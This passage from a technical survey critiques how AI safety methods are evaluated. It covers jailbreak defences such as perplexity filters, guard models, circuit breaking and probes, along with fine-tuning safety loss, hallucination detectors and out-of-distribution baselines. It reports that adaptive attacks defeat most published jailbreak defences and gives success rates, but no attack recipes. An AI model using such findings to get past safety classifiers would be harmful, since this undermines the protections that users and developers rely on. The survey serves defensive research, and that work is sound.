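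Beyer and colleagues found that few papers on defences properly report both how often the defence lets harmful requests through and how often it refuses harmless ones. Many show only that the model still does well on tests of general ability. An overcautious defence is likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon, but those tests contain few such questions.

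### Simple filters under old and new attacks

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, adapted several simple defences from research on image classifiers. One of them, a perplexity filter, exploits the fact that GCG's prompts contain gibberish. It blocks a prompt of *n* tokens if

−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens) > *T*

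so a prompt whose tokens the model finds very unlikely does not get through. The filter caught at least 99% of the GCG prompts for each of five models. A version that checked ten tokens at a time also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and up to 16% with one model. Jain and colleagues considered losing one harmless request in ten unacceptable.

They also tested a paraphrase step, in which a second model rewrites the prompt before the main model reads it. Rewriting should preserve the meaning of a legitimate request but disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording. The step requires an extra model call per request and can make answers worse.

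The perplexity filter held up in 2023 even when the attacker took it into account, because the optimisers of the time could not produce prompts that were both fluent and effective. The researchers left open whether better optimisers would change this. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, described checking a model's output as a very strong baseline where a good test for harmful output exists, and asked for adaptive evaluations of such simple defences.

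In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) protected Vicuna 7B with seven safeguards, one at a time, and tried 100 harmful requests in three independent runs. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer and the share of 100 similar but harmless requests that got no answer.

| Safeguard | Fixed older attack | Adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused |
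|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 8% |
| Perplexity-type filter | 0% | 72% | 8% |
| Linear probe, middle layer | 29% | 73% | 26% |
| Cautious system prompt | 13% | 75% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 5% | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model (8 billion parameters) | 0% | 3% | 26% |

On the fixed attack, the perplexity-type filter ties with the guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts and answers. The filter also refuses far fewer harmless requests, so it looks like the better choice. Under the adaptive attack, the filter makes no measurable difference. The probe distinguished ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but this did not help against an attacker who took the probe into account.

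Only two of these safeguards kept a clear advantage over no safeguard. Voting reduced attack success by 9 percentage points, but it runs the model several times per request. The guard model reduced attack success by 71 points, to 3%. That 3% is not an upper limit, because a different adaptive attack with one thirtieth of the search budget succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time.

Stacking all seven safeguards cut attack success to 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the guard model's 3%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%. These requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so refusal rates would be much lower on everyday traffic.

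*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated 12 published defences, for most of which the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers allowed large amounts of compute and chose a suitable attack for each defence, so the results show that attackers can defeat these defences, but not which defence is strongest. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that other comparative studies have found no defence that is best in every setting.

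### Circuit breaking and the probe baseline

In the original results, circuit breaking cut average attack success on Mistral 7B from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2, and general ability hardly changed. But R2D2 started from a different version of Mistral, so the defence alone may not explain the gap. R2D2 was also a narrow baseline because, as Beyer and colleagues point out, its training used the same target phrases that many attacks aim for. It did better than circuit breaking against GCG (7.8% versus 11.2% attack success), but PAIR, which relies less on such phrases, succeeded against it 59.9% of the time.

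Zou and colleagues ran a more useful comparison in the same paper. They trained probes on the same data, stopped the answer whenever a probe flagged a token, and set the threshold so the probes refused about as many everyday requests as circuit breaking did. The table gives average attack success over five tests.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
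| Small neural network as probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Circuit breaking | 3.1% | 11.2% |

A linear probe therefore achieved 80% of the reduction on Llama and 89% on Mistral. The comparison favoured the probes because the attacker did not know about them, whereas attacks that optimise against a model's internals could work directly on the circuit-broken model. But the probes were also weaker than they could have been, since each read only one layer and could stop an answer because of a single token. Later work at Anthropic got much better results by using every layer and averaging over neighbouring tokens. A stronger probe facing an informed attacker might do better or worse than the one in the table.

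Circuit breaking also made the models refuse more everyday requests, which tests of general ability did not show. The refusal rate on these requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached 100% attack success with a class of attack for which the original circuit breakers paper had reported 10–16%. These attacks require access to the model's internals, so the result matters most for models with public weights. However, Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges wrongly mark attacks as successful more often on circuit-broken models than on ordinary ones, so researchers need to check a sample of answers by hand.

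### Classifiers in production

Anthropic's first classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper successor. A linear probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, whose score is averaged with the probe's. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced.

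| System | Compute, relative to older design | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and convincing. The paper's headline comparison of refusal rates, 0.05% against 0.38%, is less fair, because the rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Against that baseline, refusals fell by about a third rather than seven eighths, and the system without a probe refused even less.

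The final system's lead in robustness is also uncertain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of attacks. At the two-classifier system's rate, the expected number for the same number of attempts would have been 1.7, so finding one is no evidence of an improvement. The systems also guarded different models, and the bounties and questions changed between some of the tests. The results do support the claim that the final system is about as robust as the ones that need more compute. No tester found a single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme had found such strategies for the two-classifier system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

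On about 7,000 attacks collected earlier, the probe alone nearly matched the larger classifier, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. This is encouraging for such a simple baseline, but the result comes from a fixed set of attacks. The live tests covered only the combination, so they don't measure how well the probe would do by itself.

### Safety lost through untuned fine-tuning

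Companies often fine-tune a model on their own harmless data, and the model then refuses fewer harmful requests. Researchers have proposed many defences against this and usually compare them with plain fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) observes that such experiments usually run once with fixed settings, and the effects of the learning rate and the optimiser are largely unexplored.

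Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested how much of the safety lost in fine-tuning is due to poor settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and varied the learning rate, the number of examples per update and the length of training. With the usual settings, the model answered 16.0% of harmful requests. With the best settings and no added safety examples, it answered 4.6%, and its score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. The standard remedy, mixing safety examples into the training data, gave a similar rate of 4.8% but a lower score of 4.30.

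Tuning does less well in the wider tests. The table covers the same model and data. A-GEM adjusts each update so that it does not undo what the model learned from stored safety examples. The last row is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmful jailbreaks answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Best settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
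| A-GEM | 0.6% | 43.9% | 67.6% |
| Weight averaging | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0% |

Tuning removed about 70% of the harmful answers to direct requests but only 15% of those to jailbreaks. It also made the model answer fewer harmless requests, so some of the improvement probably comes from extra caution. On two other models, Qwen 3B and Phi 3B, the tuned versions still answered 13% and 18% of direct harmful requests, while A-GEM reduced this to 2.5% and 4.6%. Using safety data therefore still works better than tuning alone. Tuning also requires some safety data, because a developer needs a set of harmful requests to find the safest settings.

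Weight averaging did best overall on Llama, but the reason is unclear. The method keeps a running average of the weights,

*θ̄*ₜ = *η* *θ̄*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *η*) *θ*ₜ

and Kim and colleagues credit it with preserving the original model's safety training. With their preferred *η* of 0.25, however, the original weights' share of the average falls below 0.1% after five steps, and one pass through Dolly takes about 1,800. The formula as written averages only the last few steps, so it cannot preserve much of the original model. The advantage also varied: on Qwen, the averaged model answered more jailbreaks than the tuned one, 70.6% against 66.7%.

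Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, argue instead that fine-tuning for capability inevitably compromises safety, and derive theoretical limits on the trade-off. Both positions can hold if the trade-off exists but badly chosen settings exaggerate it. The data also matter, since fine-tuning on ORCA, another set of harmless instructions, left Llama 2 answering at most 0.2% of harmful requests without any special tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists rival explanations for the damage, including similarity between the new data and the safety data, and safety training that affects only the first few words of an answer.

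### Special defences against mixed-in safety data

Mixing in safety examples is an old and cheap remedy. A survey, *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that a small number of them can greatly improve safety without making the model less useful. In its general form, the developer minimises

*L* = *L*(task) + λ *L*(safety)

and chooses λ to balance the two. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) objects that a good average can hide complete failures on a few requests. Its method limits how often safety gets worse, and it reports better task performance and fewer such regressions than the weighted mix. The method directly controls the quantity on which the paper scores it, while the mix minimises something else. A fair test would also search over λ as thoroughly as over the new method's settings.

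Tuning can matter more than the choice of defence. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) tried three settings for each of three rival defences and chose the least harmful one that lowered task accuracy by no more than 1%. For Antidote, one of the rivals, the chosen setting had a harmfulness score of 40 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Another setting scored 18 but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, so a slightly looser limit would have more than halved Antidote's harmfulness score. The same table gives plain fine-tuning a score of 62 and lists no settings for it. Tuning might help less here than on Dolly, since the paper is about training data that contain harmful examples.

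*HyperSafe* (2026) compares its defence for fine-tuned models with Llama Guard 4, a ready-made classifier with 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, and the defence brought it below 1% while keeping task accuracy within a point. On one dataset, Llama Guard missed 53.6% of harmful prompts and HyperSafe missed 0.1%, but HyperSafe had trained on other examples from that dataset. On two datasets new to HyperSafe, Llama Guard missed 6.5% and 6.7%, and HyperSafe missed none. These two datasets give a fairer estimate of HyperSafe's advantage, though they also use fixed prompts. Training a small classifier on HyperSafe's data, and setting it to refuse as many harmless requests as HyperSafe does, would show how much of that advantage comes from the method.

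## Faulty labels and length effects: hallucination detection and sequence likelihood

Language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, called *hallucinations*. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that should be higher when the answer is wrong, so that a developer can withhold doubtful answers or have a person check them. To test a detector, researchers run a model on hundreds or thousands of questions, label each answer right or wrong, and compute the detector's AUROC. The labels usually come from a program that compares the answer with a short reference answer. These programs make mistakes that can favour some detectors over others.

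### Ways to score an answer

The cheapest score is the *sequence likelihood*, the probability that a model gives to its own whole answer. It is the counterpart of an image classifier's probability for its top class. For a question *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens, it is the product of the token probabilities:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) · *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · *p*(*y*_T | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_T₋₁)

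Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Every factor is at most 1, so long answers tend to get low likelihoods. Two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a likelihood of 0.81, but ten give 0.35. The *length-normalised* likelihood, *p*(*y* | *x*)^(1/*T*), is 0.9 in both cases.

For *verbalised confidence*, the developer simply asks the model how sure it is and uses the number it states.

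*Semantic entropy* allows for the fact that a model can be sure of a fact but undecided about the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to the same question, group the ones that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

In the simplest version, *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and six answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also gets 0, so the method can only detect errors that vary between samples.

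Semantic entropy takes much more computation than sequence likelihood. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten extra answers per question and had GPT-3.5 group them by checking whether two answers implied each other. Grouping ten answers requires between 9 and 45 such comparisons, depending on how many groups there are. Sequence likelihood can be taken from a single *greedy* answer, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step. The model already computes this likelihood while writing the answer, so it needs no extra answers or comparisons.

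### The missing baseline

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models, including three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations. Naive entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, scored 0.691. A linear probe on the model's final activations scored 0.687. Prompting the model with its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one is true scored 0.698.

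These baselines omitted the likelihood of the greedy answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) tested it on three question sets with six models, three of them instruction-tuned. The table compares the likelihood's average AUROC with that of the answer-counting version of semantic entropy, the best overall of the paper's five entropy methods. Llama 3.1 70B served as the judge.

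| Answers and labels | Semantic entropy | Greedy likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word-overlap labels | 0.807 | 0.826 |
| Short phrases, judge labels | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Full sentences, judge labels | 0.606 | 0.617 |
| Full sentences, judge labels, instruction-tuned models only | 0.613 | 0.597 |

Over all the tests, greedy likelihood averaged 0.721 and semantic entropy 0.707. The lead is small, but a method that needs ten extra answers and a grouping model should do better than one that needs nothing extra. Semantic entropy was slightly ahead in the last row, which is the closest to the original experiments. A sentence can be worded in more ways than a short phrase, which is the problem semantic entropy was designed to solve. The two studies used different models and judges, so it is unclear why semantic entropy scored so much lower here than the original 0.790.

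On one of the datasets, Aichberger and colleagues found that the likelihood of a randomly sampled answer detected hallucinations clearly less well than the likelihood of the greedy answer. A paper that uses a sampled answer for the likelihood baseline therefore makes its own method look better.

Changing the labels affected scores more than changing the detector. On the same short answers, switching from word-overlap labels to a judge's labels lowered both detectors' scores by about 0.1.

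### How word overlap rewards length

A common labelling rule, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. If that sequence has *m* words, the answer *a* words and the reference *r* words, the score is

F1 = 2*m* / (*a* + *r*)

Researchers often label an answer wrong if it scores below 0.3. With the reference "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital city of Australia is Canberra" scores 2 / (7 + 1) = 0.25, so the rule labels it a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of six or more words scores below 0.3.

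Consider four answers to questions with one-word references:

| Length of answer | Truth | ROUGE-L label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | right | right |
| 3 words | wrong | wrong |
| 8 words | wrong | wrong |
| 9 words | right | wrong |

Suppose a detector only counts words and treats longer answers as more suspect. It ranks the wrong answer higher in two of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so its true AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. But the ROUGE-L labels mark only the two-word answer as right, and all the others are longer, so the detector's AUROC under these labels is 1. A perfect detector that gives both wrong answers a score of 1 and both right answers a score of 0 does worse under these labels. Its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.83 because it gives the nine-word answer, which is labelled wrong, the same score as the two-word answer.

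Labelling errors don't always distort a comparison like this. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that flip at random with probability *q*:

measured AUROC = (1 − 2*q*) · true AUROC + *q*

If one label in ten is wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. The gap shrinks, but the better detector still ranks higher. But Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the ranking becomes biased when the label errors and the detector's scores depend on the same variable, such as length.

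They then tested eight detectors on four datasets and four models, under seven labelling rules. Answer length was competitive under rules based on word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings, but it came last when a language model did the labelling. The researchers also had four people label each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed best with these human labels, which suggests that length had scored well because the other rules produced faulty labels.

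The same bias favours sequence likelihood, because likelihood falls as answers get longer. Santilli and colleagues think this may explain its high rank in an earlier benchmark. When Aichberger and colleagues tested sequence likelihood on short phrases, its lead over semantic entropy shrank from 0.019 with word-overlap labels to 0.011 with a judge, so the labels may account for some of the lead but probably not all.

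### Detectors under better labels

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) relabelled two models' answers on three datasets (NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA), using GPT-4o-mini as a judge instead of ROUGE-L. The table gives the average AUROC when the prompts contained no worked examples. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the length-normalised likelihood. Eigenscore measures how much the model's activations vary between sampled answers, and eRank is a related measure that the team adapted for the comparison.

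| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Eigenscore beat semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy beat every other detector on both with the judge's labels. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it probably gained a lot from the ROUGE-L labels' bias against long answers.

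Janiak and colleagues sometimes overstate how much scores fell. Their headline result is a 45.9% drop for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584, but they divided the difference by the new value. Relative to the old value, the drop is 31%. They also conclude that all methods fell steeply, but semantic entropy and perplexity improved slightly on Llama. Their check against human labels used 200 answers chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so it shows which to trust when they disagree but not how often ROUGE-L is wrong overall.

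A simpler experiment shows the fault in ROUGE-L more directly. The researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no information. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

The paper also tested length as a detector, using prompts with five worked examples and scoring against the judge's labels. The average length of several sampled answers scored 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral. On Mistral, only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. On Llama, semantic entropy (0.773), perplexity (0.784) and Eigenscore (0.747) all did better. Length carried some information, since wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels. But on average it did worse than semantic entropy, although the paper suggests that length can rival or exceed it.

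### Judges with the same fault

Replacing word overlap with a judge doesn't guarantee good labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with a person's labels for 900 answers from three models. Under one prompt, the judge had to check whether the reference supported the answer. Under another, it had to flag only contradictions and false claims, and accept correct details that the reference didn't mention.

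With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the person had accepted. With the other prompt, it flagged 40 of them but missed 17 real errors. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms changed much less, from 28 to 24. In another test with the stricter prompt, removing the extra material from answers cut the rate of false alarms from 52.9% to 23.2%, so a judge can penalise length much as ROUGE-L does. Farquhar and colleagues had asked GPT-4 whether each full-sentence answer meant the same as the reference. Valjakka and colleagues count this as a strict test, although Farquhar's team did check its labels against people's.

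Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging a detector's results over several judges and prompts because, with a single judge, the standard deviation of an AUROC estimate can reach 0.04, which is larger than the lead many papers report. They also measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the labelling rule that favours a detector most. The table shows how often each detector finished in the top three on question answering.

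| Detector | Averaged judges | Most flattering labels |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Greedy likelihood | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |

All three researchers who had proposed greedy likelihood as a detector worked on this study. With the study's better labels, a version of semantic entropy ranked ahead of their method, though no detector was best on every kind of task. Length normalisation seems to help semantic entropy but hurt the likelihood of a single answer, so a fair comparison needs to test both methods with and without it.

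### Asking the model how sure it is

Verbalised confidence is useful when a developer can't see token probabilities. Researchers have disagreed about whether it is also better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, and a 2024 study by Ni and colleagues that favoured token probabilities on less common questions. (A *calibrated* model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence.)

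Kim and Kang show that the result can depend on what text comes before the answer when researchers compute its probability. They took five instruction-tuned models and four datasets, and had each model give an answer and a confidence in one reply. They then kept the answers and labels fixed, and computed each answer's length-normalised likelihood in different contexts:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
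| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Likelihood after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Likelihood after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Stated confidence beats the likelihood only if the likelihood is computed under a different prompt from the one the model answered. Most of the difference came from the instruction to give a short guess. When the prompt included that instruction but didn't ask for confidence, the likelihood did about as well as stated confidence. Computing the likelihood from the bare question therefore gives stated confidence a weak baseline.

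Further training for chat can make token probabilities poorly calibrated, but they can still be useful for detection because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The title of a 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, which Aichberger and colleagues cite, reports that chat models' probabilities are miscalibrated but still predict correctness on multiple-choice questions. In Kim and Kang's tests, the likelihood was too low on average after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. A developer with some labelled answers can correct this kind of overall bias by rescaling the scores, which leaves their order unchanged.

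Small chat models often state much more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Rescaling these scores can't help much, because nearly all the answers have the same score. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence calculated from token probabilities.

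Larger recent models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. The benchmark did not test token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether they are better or worse than stated confidence on these models.

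### Length in reasoning models

Recent models often write out long reasoning before they answer, so the length of their responses can vary more. *U-Space* (2026) tested detectors on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, almost the same as a trained detector's 0.688. Controlling for length reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.524.

Length can predict errors even when the labels are correct. In competition mathematics, a program can check the final answer exactly, and harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 for length on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. A developer who only wants to catch errors in mathematics could reasonably use length, but a researcher who claims that a detector measures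 uncertainty needs to show that it works among answers of similar length. In the same paper, a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in one model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after the researchers removed the effect of length.

Some gains survive this control. The method in *U-Space* lost only 0.018 and stayed ahead of the best baseline by 0.019 to 0.047, depending on the model. *UMAS* (2026) introduces a detector for systems in which several language models work together. Its lead over the best baseline shrank from 0.120 to 0.082 when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. Adding the detector's score to a model that predicted correctness from sequence likelihood and length raised the AUROC by 0.041 on average, so the score contains information that the two simple measures lack.

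### Trained probes

A probe trained on labelled answers can outperform all the simple scores. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained linear probes and LoRA probes to flag false names, dates and similar details as a model writes. On short trivia answers, the LoRA probes scored above 0.96, while the entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.94 on one model and 0.84 on another. The lead was larger on long answers. Token entropy and semantic entropy scored 0.71 to 0.74 on one long-form test and 0.60 to 0.67 on another, while LoRA probes on three further models scored 0.87 to 0.90 on long answers. Token entropy beat semantic entropy in five of these six comparisons and needed no extra samples.

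The probes were trained on labelled examples, which the entropy methods did not need. This advantage is fair if a developer can get labels for the kind of question users will ask, but it is less certain on other kinds of question. Farquhar and colleagues' probe got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, but it was also a weak version of the method, trained on 400 examples and using only the model's final activations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) used 1,800 examples and found that probes on middle layers consistently generalized better to new kinds of data than probes on the last layer. In the same study, sequence likelihood was the best method without labels on short answers, but all the methods without labels performed close to chance on long ones.

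Training labels matter as much as test labels. According to *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), researchers have trained probes on ROUGE-L labels as well as judges' labels, and a probe trained on ROUGE-L could learn to detect long answers. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy don't need correctness labels, but *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that they failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, while probes trained on correctness succeeded. Its tests included questions about common misconceptions, on which models are often confidently wrong.

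*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested two trained probes on the harder task of finding the step where a model's reasoning goes wrong. Both scored below a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

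## Choosing favourable test sets: out-of-distribution detection and softmax confidence

An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal will label a photograph of a car as one of those animals, sometimes with high confidence. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) detection means flagging inputs unlike the training data, so that a system can ask a person or switch to a safe default. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated it as a safety problem because classifiers often fail silently. Their example was a medical model that confidently diagnoses difficult cases it should refer to a person. When they gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

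"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) proposed a very simple detector as a baseline, which uses the classifier's highest softmax probability as its confidence score. Researchers have since published dozens of detectors meant to beat it. Whether they beat it depends on the test images and on whether the aim is to detect new kinds of object or the classifier's own wrong answers.

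### Four scores

A classifier computes a number for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits *z*₁, …, *z*_K into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the largest of these, and Hendrycks and Gimpel used a low MSP as the sign of an unfamiliar input. Three well-known successors use other numbers from the same classifier:

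- The *maximum logit* is the largest *z*ₖ, taken before the softmax.
- The *energy score* is ln Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), apart from a minus sign in some papers.
- The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the activations *h* from which the classifier computes its logits. It is the smallest value over the classes *c* of (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c), where *μ*_c is the average activation for class *c* in training and *S* is the covariance matrix. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training images vary little.

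The table compares MSP, maximum logit and energy for three images.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | 0.94 | 5 | 5.07 |
| (10, 7, 6) | 0.94 | 10 | 10.07 |
| (10, 10, 1) | 0.50 | 10 | 10.69 |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the differences between logits, so it ignores their overall size. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, prefer the maximum logit because they cite evidence that unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker activations. For example, if an unknown object gave logits of (5, 2, 1) and a known one gave (10, 7, 6), both would have the same MSP, but the known object would have the higher maximum logit.

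In the opposite case, an image strongly activates two known classes, such as two similar breeds of dog, giving logits of (10, 10, 1). This image looks as familiar as any by maximum logit or energy. MSP is more useful here because its low value indicates that the classifier's answer could easily be wrong.

### How the second dataset changes the result

To test a detector, researchers usually train a classifier on one dataset and mix its test examples with examples from another. Some pairs of datasets are far easier to tell apart than others. In the original paper, MSP had an AUROC of 0.99 for telling handwritten digits from uniform noise, but 0.85 for telling them from printed letters. The range was wider for text. With a classifier trained on film reviews, MSP detected product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95, while with a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, it detected words from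 blogs with an AUROC of 0.61.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, reviewed more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some papers used images with obvious resizing artefacts, which make detection trivial. Others tuned their detectors on the same unfamiliar images they used for the final score.

The OpenOOD team compared about 40 methods on four benchmarks, tuning them on unfamiliar images whose categories did not appear in the test. "Near" test sets resemble the training data, while "far" ones contain images such as digits or textures. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, the team sorted the sets into near and far by how well existing detectors performed on them. The table gives AUROCs for two of the benchmarks. *Nearest neighbours* measures the distance to the most similar training images, and ASH removes most of a late layer's activations before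 computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.771 | 0.876 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
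| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH beats MSP by more than 0.10 on the far ImageNet sets but loses to it by about 0.13 on the near CIFAR-10 sets. Nearest neighbours beats MSP on both the near and far CIFAR-10 sets but trails it by 0.05 on the near ImageNet sets. A researcher could therefore report a large gain or a large loss for the same detector by choosing different test sets, without any error in the experiment.

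ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, two early rivals to MSP, are among the detectors that were originally tuned on test images. Both scored below MSP on CIFAR-10 when the OpenOOD team tuned them on separate images, so that earlier tuning may explain part of their original advantage.

Temperature scaling was the only detector that beat MSP in all eight comparisons, which covered near and far out-of-distribution data on the four benchmarks. Its lead ranged from less than 0.001 to 0.023. It is barely a different method from MSP, since it divides every logit by the same constant before the softmax.

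### Known objects in the test images

A test of whether a detector can spot new objects is valid only if the test images contain no known objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K classifiers. They found objects from the 1,000 known classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species and 41.6% from SSB-hard, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from a set of plant photographs.

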